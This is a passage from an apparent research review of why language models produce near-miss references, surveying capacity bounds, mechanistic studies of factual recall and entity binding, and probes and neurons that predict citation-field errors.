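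Instructing a model to omit details it is unsure of may not be enough to prevent near misses. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but the model still gave wrong volumes and pages in all four printed examples, though it omitted them from at least one invented reference. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in Topaz and colleagues' test show that a model can decline to give a whole reference, but to avoid near misses it would have to decide whether to leave out each field separately.

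### Whether the bound applies to references

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their own argument applies to references. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs and in several indexes, so a large training collection should be missing few papers other than very recent ones. They see no statistical reason why models must invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause.

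Developers remove duplicates from training data and don't include every web page, so a model may see fewer copies of a fact than the web contains. This could contribute to errors in the page ranges of obscure papers, but it can't explain errors about famous papers.

It is hard to tell whether a language model has enough capacity to store references accurately. Recording a paper's journal, year, volume and first page takes about 32 bits, assuming 1,000 possible journals, 30 years, 100 volumes and 1,000 first pages. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, these four fields would take up 16 parameters per paper, or 1.6 billion for 100 million papers. Titles and author lists would need considerably more. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters could hold all this in principle, but references share that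 capacity with everything else in the training text, and training may not store them efficiently.

If capacity does run out, a model can make errors even with perfect data and ideal training. Guo and Li (2026) show this in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, which treats recognizing random facts as checking whether a claim belongs to a list. They prove that when memory is limited and true facts are sparse among plausible claims, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than forget facts or abstain. The result covers how many false claims a model accepts, but not whether they resemble near misses.

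Another objection, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, is that Kalai and Vempala count as a fact only what the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia omits. The 2025 version avoids this problem by separating valid answers from errors directly.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary also fits some fields better than others. Volume numbers, for example, are not arbitrary when they follow from the journal and year. The year itself has few plausible wrong values, so E is small. If there are ten, the term 2/E subtracts 20 percentage points, and the bound can be above zero only if s is above 20%. First page numbers fit the theory much better than volumes or years.

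### A record with several arbitrary components

Kalai and colleagues count any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, and they acknowledge that this ignores degrees of error. A reference with one wrong page number counts the same as an invented paper. We can distinguish the two only if we apply the theory to each field of the reference separately.

Niimi suggests that models get some fields wrong because those fields are rarer in training text. Suppose the text lacks the title of 2% of the papers that users ask about, the journal of 10% and the pages of 30%. Suppose also that any paper missing its title is missing the other two fields, and any paper missing its journal is missing its pages. If a model always guesses missing fields wrongly, 30% of the records contain an error. Only 2% are wrong in all three fields, and the other 28% are near misses.

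Adding arbitrary components also strengthens the bound for the whole record. Eleven possible years, 50 journals and 500 first pages make 275,000 combinations, so the term 2/E is close to zero. But the bound counts all wrong combinations equally, although most are wrong in every field and some differ from the correct record only in the year.

The statistical theory does not easily explain why GPT-4.1 gave the wrong venue for the paper on retrieval-augmented generation. The paper has more than 12,000 citations, so its venue must have appeared in print many times. The error more likely came from how the model stored or retrieved the record, or from the prompt's request for recent papers, than from the venue being missing from the training text.

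## How models look up facts and tie attributes to entities

To find out why a model gives the wrong venue for a famous paper, researchers would have to look inside the model while it recalls the venue. So far they have mostly studied simpler facts, using prompts that name one entity and leave one attribute for the model to fill in. For example, a model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

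### One query, step by step

The standard account divides the recall of such a fact into three steps:

1. The early and middle layers gather attributes of Beats Music at the last token of its name, "Music". MLPs do most of this work.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final token draws on the vector at "Music" and extracts one attribute, the owner.

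Attention carries information only forward through the text, so the attributes gathered at "Music" can't depend on the question that comes later in the prompt. The model therefore has to gather many of them in advance.

The main evidence for the first step comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method uses three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the prediction depends on.

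Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or almost half. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

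Meng and colleagues edited facts by changing the weights of one MLP layer, which they treated as an associative memory. After the edit, the model gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. This success rate is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it seems, because Hase and colleagues later found that edits often work best in layers other than those identified by causal tracing.

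In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the other two steps in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J by stopping the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens for several layers in a row. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the information about the subject does.

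They converted the vector at the end of the subject's name into scores for every token in the vocabulary to see what information it held about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across all subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens in the later layers also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

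One of their examples suggests how a wrong component could enter at this stage. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If a model gathers a neighbouring country's attributes along with the right ones, a wrong capital is already available when the model is asked for the capital. This is a single example, and reading a vector through the vocabulary only approximates its contents.

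The evidence for the third step is the least complete. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer's update to the final token gave the model's answer the highest score of any token. In those cases, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it rather than passing on whatever was most prominent. MLPs can also extract attributes, as they did in Ravfogel and colleagues' small models.

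### How separate contributions add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that attention in Pythia-2.8B, an open model, extracts other attributes besides the one the prompt asks for, so it is less selective than this account suggests. Because the final scores are roughly a linear function of the residual stream, the researchers could calculate how much each attention head raised or lowered the score of each possible answer.

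Some attention heads use the subject's name to promote its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head promoted "basketball". Other heads use the relation to promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLPs at the final token also promote answers of the right type. The correct answer usually ranks highest because it is promoted based on both the subject and the relation.

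For "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", Pythia ranked Manchester first, followed by Cambridge and Edinburgh. "Computer science" came 14th and "Bletchley Park", where Turing broke codes, came 30th. In most examples that Chughtai and colleagues print, the top wrong answers of the right type rank above the subject's other attributes. This may partly explain why a model that gets the journal in a reference wrong still names a journal.

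Adding up contributions can also produce a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose a model has to name the venue of a little-known paper that appeared in the journal *Neural Networks*. The scores below are made up.

| Possible answer | Support from the paper's title | Support from the request for a venue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Networks* (correct) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| NeurIPS | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
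| The first author's surname | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

After conversion to probabilities, NeurIPS gets 57% and *Neural Networks* 35%. NeurIPS comes out ahead because it is a common answer to questions about venues, even though nothing connects it with this paper. If the paper were better known and its title gave twice as much support, *Neural Networks* would total 5.0 and come out well ahead.

This error would count as a substitution, as Llama 2's overuse of Joseph Story's name does, even though the model hasn't confused the paper with any particular record. If the title also resembled that of a famous NeurIPS paper, NeurIPS would get some support from the first column too, and the output alone wouldn't show how much each source contributed.

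The evidence for this mechanism comes from only 106 prompts, mostly about common categories such as sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues found similar types of head in several other models. Their early results suggest that in larger models, the heads that promote answers of the right type depend more on the subject. If so, the bias towards common answers might be weaker in commercial models.

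### What later work changed

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most, as expected. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers at the end of the subject's name also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

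Their tests gave conflicting results on this. When they restored an activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting off the most influential attention layer reduced the effect of the restoration by only 8%, while cutting off the most influential MLP layer reduced it by 84%. A third test, which blocked each type of layer completely, again pointed to early attention. The researchers trust this test more because information can flow around a single missing attention layer.

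Early attention could also matter without storing any facts, because a model that can't combine "Michael" with "Jordan" will fail to recall his sport no matter which of its weights hold that fact. Choe and colleagues suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens may play a part. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model in a family. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost the most when they blocked its early attention layers.

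*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) makes a larger revision. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they first froze the vector at her name after a given layer, so that later layers couldn't develop it further, and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, Llama needed no further processing of the name after about layer 5 of 32, and Qwen after about layer 8 of 36.

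They then looked for the layers the model needs before that point. They passed Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and gave the others the vectors for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the layers that Merkel's vector had skipped. Nearly every fact required several layers. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial vector as a step.

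"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's routes better than Llama's, since about 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% of Llama's. The evidence for redundancy is clearer, because more than 80% of facts in both models had a second route through different, mostly deeper layers. But Hochman and colleagues found these second routes by intervening on the models, and they don't know whether the models use them in normal operation. The search also accepted only routes that led to the right answer, so it can't show whether other routes lead to wrong answers.

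Much of the standard account holds up. Models gather attributes at the entity's name in the early and middle layers, and later tokens use them. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the finished vector at the name with another entity's, both models failed to give the right answer in more than 99% of cases. Early MLPs also matter in most models tested so far.

In 44.5% of Llama's cases, the entity's finished vector wasn't enough on its own, and the model also needed versions of it from earlier layers. Facts don't each sit in one particular MLP layer, and the model doesn't always complete the entity's vector before using it. If a fact is spread out like this, a wrong journal is unlikely to be a single faulty entry that a developer could find and correct.

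### Binding facts in the prompt

When a prompt mentions several entities, the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, as well as recall facts from its weights. Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model can recall from its weights that Thailand's capital is Bangkok, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt and record it in its activations as it reads.

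Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with a kind of tag. In the simplest version, the vectors for the k-th person e and the k-th country a are:

person vector = f(e) + b(k)
country vector = g(a) + c(k)

The first term of each sum represents the person or country. The second is a binding vector, which depends only on whether the pair comes first, second and so on in the prompt. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding vector corresponds to Bob's.

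To test this, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging over many prompts. They then used this difference to swap the tags in LLaMA-30B without changing the people or the countries. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the original prompt supports.

| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
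|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags makes the model attach each person to the other's country. Swapping both sets makes the tags match again, so the right answers return. Adding random vectors instead has almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags to match people with countries. Swapping one set in effect causes substitution errors, because the model still has every person and country but pairs them wrongly.

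Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism. They also found that models have more trouble distinguishing tags that lie close together.

Longer lists require more than a tag for position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) identified three ways models retrieve an item from a list. In the paper's example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last-token activation from the second prompt into the run on the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism predicts a different answer.

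| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The answer goes with "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the word "pie" | Pie |

The need for the reflexive mechanism becomes clear when a question gives the later word and asks for the earlier one. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because the model hasn't read that far. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name tagged "tea" and needs a pointer to the name itself.

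Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, the positional signal spread over several neighbouring groups and determined only about 20% of the answers. No mechanism exactly predicted some of the answers, but many of these came from groups close to the indicated position. A formula that combines all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that every item is equally likely.

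When a model swaps facts in the prompt, it should therefore typically confuse near neighbours in the middle of a list. That could matter for models with web search, which may have to copy one reference from a page that lists dozens. The lexical mechanism is weak when two entities share a name. In the passages about two Dick Hanleys that Chiang and Lee gave to Llama 2, the name alone would have matched both men. Nobody has tested either case with these interventions, and the neighbour swaps that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report occurred after they had altered the model's activations.

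Errors that occur without any intervention also tend to reuse values from the prompt. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models long sequences that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as visual art and musical instruments, then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
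|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the prompt | 0.9% | 0.2% |

When these models give a wrong value, they nearly always substitute an existing value rather than make one up. But the test can't show how well they keep similar entities apart, because matching values by type should be enough to prevent most mistakes between categories. A test with two papers that both need a journal would be harder.

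Binding is also unreliable when facts change partway through a prompt. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used stories in which objects move in and out of numbered boxes. From the last token of CodeLlama-13B, probes could read the contents of the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy for the state of all the boxes stayed below 30%. The model seems to collect the relevant information once the question is clear, rather than keep a running record. It handles a removal by suppressing the object everywhere, not just in the box it was removed from, which leads to predictable mistakes.

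### Binding facts in the weights

A model creates binding vectors while it processes a prompt, so they can't be what ties a paper to its journal in the weights. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often fails when asked who Mary Stone's husband is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse, and it is the best-known evidence that binding in the weights is incomplete.

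Calderon and colleagues included reversed questions in their test, so some of the facts they classed as stored but not recallable may have been recallable in one direction.

The standard account of recall offers an explanation for why a model that has learned that A is B needs separate training to answer the reverse question. According to Chughtai and colleagues, learning that A is B strengthens the circuit that gathers attributes at A's name and extracts B, but it doesn't teach the model to gather A at B's name. They add that models usually represent a name differently when reading it than when writing it.

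Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the deeper cause is a failure to bind everything the model learns about an entity into one concept. They trained small transformers on made-up facts and their reverses. For a separate group of entities, they showed the models only one direction of each fact and tested the other. When each entity had a single vector of its own, the models learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first.

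The researchers then gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with each token appearing in the names of ten entities. The models now got 0.0% of the reversed facts right at every depth the researchers tried, whether or not the models used the same vectors for input and output tokens. Separate input and output vectors therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is inconsistency, meaning that a model forms one representation of Mary Stone when her name is in the question and another when her name is the answer. The second is entanglement, meaning that learning about one entity changes the representation of another with a similar name. They derive the size of this effect for a single MLP layer. If a and b are the vectors for two entities, one training step changes a by:

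Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α·β) g_b

Here α and β are the patterns of neuron activity that produce a and b, and η is the step size. The gradients gₐ and g_b show how the training loss would change if each vector moved. The first term corrects a, and the second is the effect on a of correcting b, which is proportional to the overlap α·β. If both patterns have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, a correction that moves b by one unit also moves a by 0.3 units in the same direction.

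For references, this would mean that training on one Goodfellow paper also shifts the representation of the other, because their titles are almost the same. Entanglement occurs while the model is learning a fact, earlier than the interference in a simple associative memory, which occurs when the model reads the fact out.

To test the first cause, they trained a model to predict the vector for the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. This made the model use the same representation in both roles, and it could then reverse many facts. To test the second, they increased the number of entities that shared each name token. Performance fell sharply, almost to zero in some deeper models with 20 entities per token. Wider models did only slightly better. A memory layer that keeps the activity patterns for different names apart helped much more, with about the same number of parameters, so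 a lack of capacity wasn't the main problem.

These experiments are good evidence that both causes can prevent a model from learning to reverse facts. They are less informative about near misses, because Wang and Sun measured how well models reversed facts but did not check whether the wrong answers belonged to entities with similar names. If they often did, that would be direct evidence that entanglement causes substitutions. The redesigned models also depended on the researchers knowing where each name ended and that each name belonged to one entity, conditions that real text doesn't meet.

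### From one attribute to a whole reference

Nobody appears to have traced through a model's circuits how one part of a stored multi-part fact gets swapped. This research covers facts with a single attribute, so applying it to near misses in references is still an inference.

The closest work is *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, the test of nine open models without search. It identified a small set of neurons for each citation field whose activity predicts errors in that field. Amplifying these neurons caused more errors, so they influence whether a field is right. But the result doesn't show where the wrong value comes from, or whether it belongs to another paper. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) analyses a citation circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, but it studies whether the model cites a document that is already in the prompt. That depends largely on whether the document and the question mention the same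 entities.

The single-attribute results may not generalize. Geva et al., Choe et al. and Hochman et al. studied only prompts that the model answered correctly, and Chughtai et al. required the right answer to be among the top ten. Recall may work differently when it fails. Most of the answers were also single words, whereas an author list can run to dozens of tokens. Finally, a model that writes a reference has to combine binding in the weights with binding in the text, which researchers have studied separately.

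A model could get a paper's venue wrong at several points. The vector for the paper's title might promote another paper's venue, as Sukarno's vector promoted "Bangkok". It might promote the right venue, but too weakly to outrank a more common one. Or the model might write a wrong author first and then base the venue on that author's name.

Existing methods could help separate these cases in an open model that repeatedly gives a paper the venue of a similar one. Researchers could replace the title's vector with that of an unrelated, little-known paper. If the model still gave the same wrong venue, the title probably wasn't its source. They could also block attention to the author names and check whether the model then gave the right venue. Some results would be hard to interpret, because a model that loses one route to the wrong venue may still reach it by another.

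## Internal signals of knowing and not knowing

When a model gives the wrong venue for a paper, its activations might still contain a sign that the venue is unreliable, or information about the right one. There is fairly good evidence that models have internal signals for whether they recognise an entity, but weaker evidence that they have a separate signal for each field of a reference.

### Features for known and unknown entities

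Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise.

The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team discarded the cases in between, then looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types of entity.

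The best features distinguish names that look almost the same. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Invented paper titles often resemble real ones in a similar way, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test papers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of the smaller Gemma while it read 100 questions about unknown entities. The model then refused to answer nearly all of them. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so these results show what the features can do under a strong intervention. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights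 so that the model could no longer write in the "unknown" direction, which is more convincing evidence because the intervention is gentler. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

The features also seem to affect recall itself. Adding the "unknown" direction at a familiar name made later attention heads, including those that extract attributes, attend less to that name.

However, Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model gets two of its attributes right, no matter how many others it gets wrong. If the model recalls a paper's title and first author but not its venue, the paper could easily count as known. They also found a feature that responds to the whole question and is more active before wrong answers. In an older Gemma model, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73, so it carries some information about the particular fact, but not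 enough to rely on.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how similar features determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers a question. They built an approximate copy of the model that replaces its MLP neurons with 30 million interpretable features. They mapped which features in the copy affect which others, then tested the results on the original model.

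When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it declined to answer. When they gave it the same question as an unfinished sentence, without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". They attribute the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates by default and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress that group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

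Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Haiku made a more revealing mistake without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. None were active for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "known answer" features enough, Haiku declined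 to name a Karpathy paper too.

The answer about Karpathy is a substitution, since he didn't write the paper Haiku named. Lindsey and colleagues call it a reasonable guess for a model that associates him with deep learning. They assume that Haiku didn't know any of his papers, but they don't report asking it who wrote them. It may have known one and failed to recall it from his name. In either case, recognising his name was enough for Haiku to answer, even though it didn't have a correct title available.

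The researchers conclude that the circuit they found is "only a part of the story". They had to activate the features much more strongly than the model itself does, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes.

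These examples all ask for a single fact, but if something similar happens with references, a familiar title could suppress refusal for the whole record, including fields the model can't recall. That would help explain why GPT-4.1 filled in volumes and page numbers after Niimi told it to leave uncertain fields empty.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

A signal based on familiarity should work worst for errors about familiar things. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 short factual prompts. They divided wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the subject. They called an error "associated" if blocking attention to the subject's name changed the output more than it did for an average correct answer. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which training text often mentions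 with him. The other errors are closer to blind guesses.

For Llama 3 8B, the mix depended heavily on how popular the subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. They were also much harder to detect. A probe on the last token's activations separated ordinary errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its answer also helped detect ordinary errors (0.86), but was no better than chance for associated ones (0.49).

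This result follows partly from how the researchers defined associated errors, which they selected for their reliance on the subject. But the definition doesn't determine how probable the answers are or what the activations look like. Cheang and colleagues conclude that such signals mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true.

That makes substitutions in references to famous papers harder to detect. If a strong association led GPT-4.1 to give the wrong venue for the paper on retrieval-augmented generation, its activations might have looked much like those behind a correct answer. The comparison isn't exact, because "Chicago" is a fact about the right person used for the wrong relation, whereas a swapped venue often belongs to another paper.

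### Probes for separate citation fields

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* makes the most direct attempt to find an error signal for each field of a reference. The researchers tested nine models, then looked inside Qwen2.5-32B, which produced the most fully correct references. They put tags around each field of its finished references, ran the text back through the model and recorded the activations at every token. For each field and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the field was correct from the activations at that field's own tokens. They trained and tested the probes on separate topics.

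The probes worked well within a field, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 in the main comparison. The best layer varied considerably.

| Field | How the probe's AUC changed across the 64 layers |
|---|---|
| Authors | Lowest at layer 8 (0.892), highest at layer 46 (0.935) |
| Title | Highest at the last layer (0.888) |
| DOI | Roughly flat, around 0.878 |
| Venue | Roughly flat, around 0.824 |
| Year | Highest at layer 2 (0.830), down to 0.790 by layer 62 |

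A probe trained on one field performed near chance on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The researchers infer that the model represents errors in each field separately.

Each probe reads the tokens of a value that has already been written, so the probes can't show whether a model has committed to an error before it writes anything, although they were introduced for that purpose.

### Reading knowledge or reading the text

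A probe given the written value may learn only which values tend to be wrong. The year is the clearest case. By layer 2 the model has done very little processing, so the activations still mostly reflect the digits and the surrounding words. *GhostCite*'s test also showed that recent years are much more suspicious than older ones. A probe that recognised only "2025" could therefore do well without any access to the model's knowledge.

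Author lists offer similar clues. Invented lists may contain more common surnames, and a token late in a list shows that the list is long, which makes an error more likely. Even when the data is split by topic, a famous paper can appear under one topic in training and another in testing. The author probe already scored 0.892 at its worst layer, so the deeper layers added at most 0.043. That rise is better evidence that the model computes something beyond the wording, but it is small.

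The failure to transfer is also easy to explain. Titles are made of words, years are made of digits, and DOIs are nearly arbitrary strings, so a probe that has learned to treat generic title words as a sign of error can't apply that to a year such as "2019".

Even a perfect shared signal might transfer poorly. In the earlier illustration, Qwen knew 10.4% of its references completely and got each field of the other references right or wrong independently. It got 43% of the years right, so a signal for "knows this paper" would pick out 0.104 / 0.43, or 24%, of the correct years. The rest would be indistinguishable from the wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5, or 0.62. The AUC would be between 0.59 and 0.63 for titles, venues and DOIs, but 0.83 for authors, because most correct author lists would come from papers the model knew completely.

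In that illustration, we can learn little from low transfer to four of the fields, but low transfer to the author field suggests that the probes for the other fields didn't detect whether the model knew the paper. The model could still have an internal signal of this, perhaps at the end of the title, where none of these probes was trained.

The separation also varies by model. In the same transfer test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes did noticeably better on fields they hadn't been trained on.

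Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found a similar drop between subject areas. Across five smaller models, classifiers based on individual neurons had an average AUC of 0.78 in the area they were trained on and 0.56 in other areas. The areas included trivia questions, sentiment in financial news and flaws in computer code, so the tasks differed in much more than subject. They interpret the drop as evidence of separate mechanisms, but it may partly reflect different kinds of text, as with citation fields.

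Several controls would help settle the matter. Researchers could train the same probes on the words alone, or on the activations of a model that hadn't written the references. If those probes did equally well, Qwen's own knowledge wouldn't be needed to explain the result. Researchers could also compare references that contain the same value, such as a "2020" that is right for one paper and wrong for another. Finally, they could put an identical marker before every field and read the activations there, before the model has written the value. If probes still failed to transfer from one field's marker to another's, the case for separate signals would be much stronger.

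### Turning neurons up and down

The researchers behind the citation probes also searched for individual neurons that predict errors. They measured each neuron's contribution to the output of its MLP layer as

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the vector through which it affects the output, and y is the layer's whole output. They averaged this over the tokens of a field and fitted a classifier that uses as few neurons as possible. To avoid lucky picks, they repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and whose activity went with errors. Out of nearly 1.8 million neurons, this left 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed.

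The selected neurons therefore predict errors in the written text. To test whether the neurons also cause errors, the researchers multiplied their activations by a fixed factor and had Qwen write roughly 100 new references per condition. The table gives the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | Unchanged | Neurons off | Neurons × 2 | Neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
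| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the neurons improved titles and authors by about six points each, left DOIs almost unchanged, and made years and venues worse. With samples this small, the standard error of a difference is also about six points, so the two improvements could be due to chance.

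Amplification had larger effects, and the researchers regard it as their clearest evidence of a cause. But they only switched random neurons off and never amplified them, and multiplying any few hundred active neurons by four might damage the output. The title neurons had the largest effect, which wasn't specific to titles. When these neurons were amplified to four times their normal activation, author accuracy fell to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%.

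The effects of suppression weren't field-specific either. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it. The DOI neurons came closest to a field-specific effect. Amplifying them fourfold reduced accuracy only for DOIs and raised it for every other field.

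The design also has the same problem as Mobini and colleagues' test of reasoning effort. The model chose its own papers each time, so it may have listed different ones under each condition. This may be why title accuracy fell by 16 points when a tiny fraction of the neurons, picked at random, were switched off.

### Right answers that a model doesn't produce

An error signal would be more useful if the model also contained the right value. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models store answers they don't give. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and book authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models. If the true answer wasn't among the samples, they added it.

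They then ranked the candidates in different ways and measured how often a right answer scored above a wrong one. Some rankings used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would judge an answer true when asked. The internal ranking used a linear probe on the model's activations for both the question and a candidate.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

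| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | About 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (accepted as correct) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | About 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | About 0 | 0.002 |

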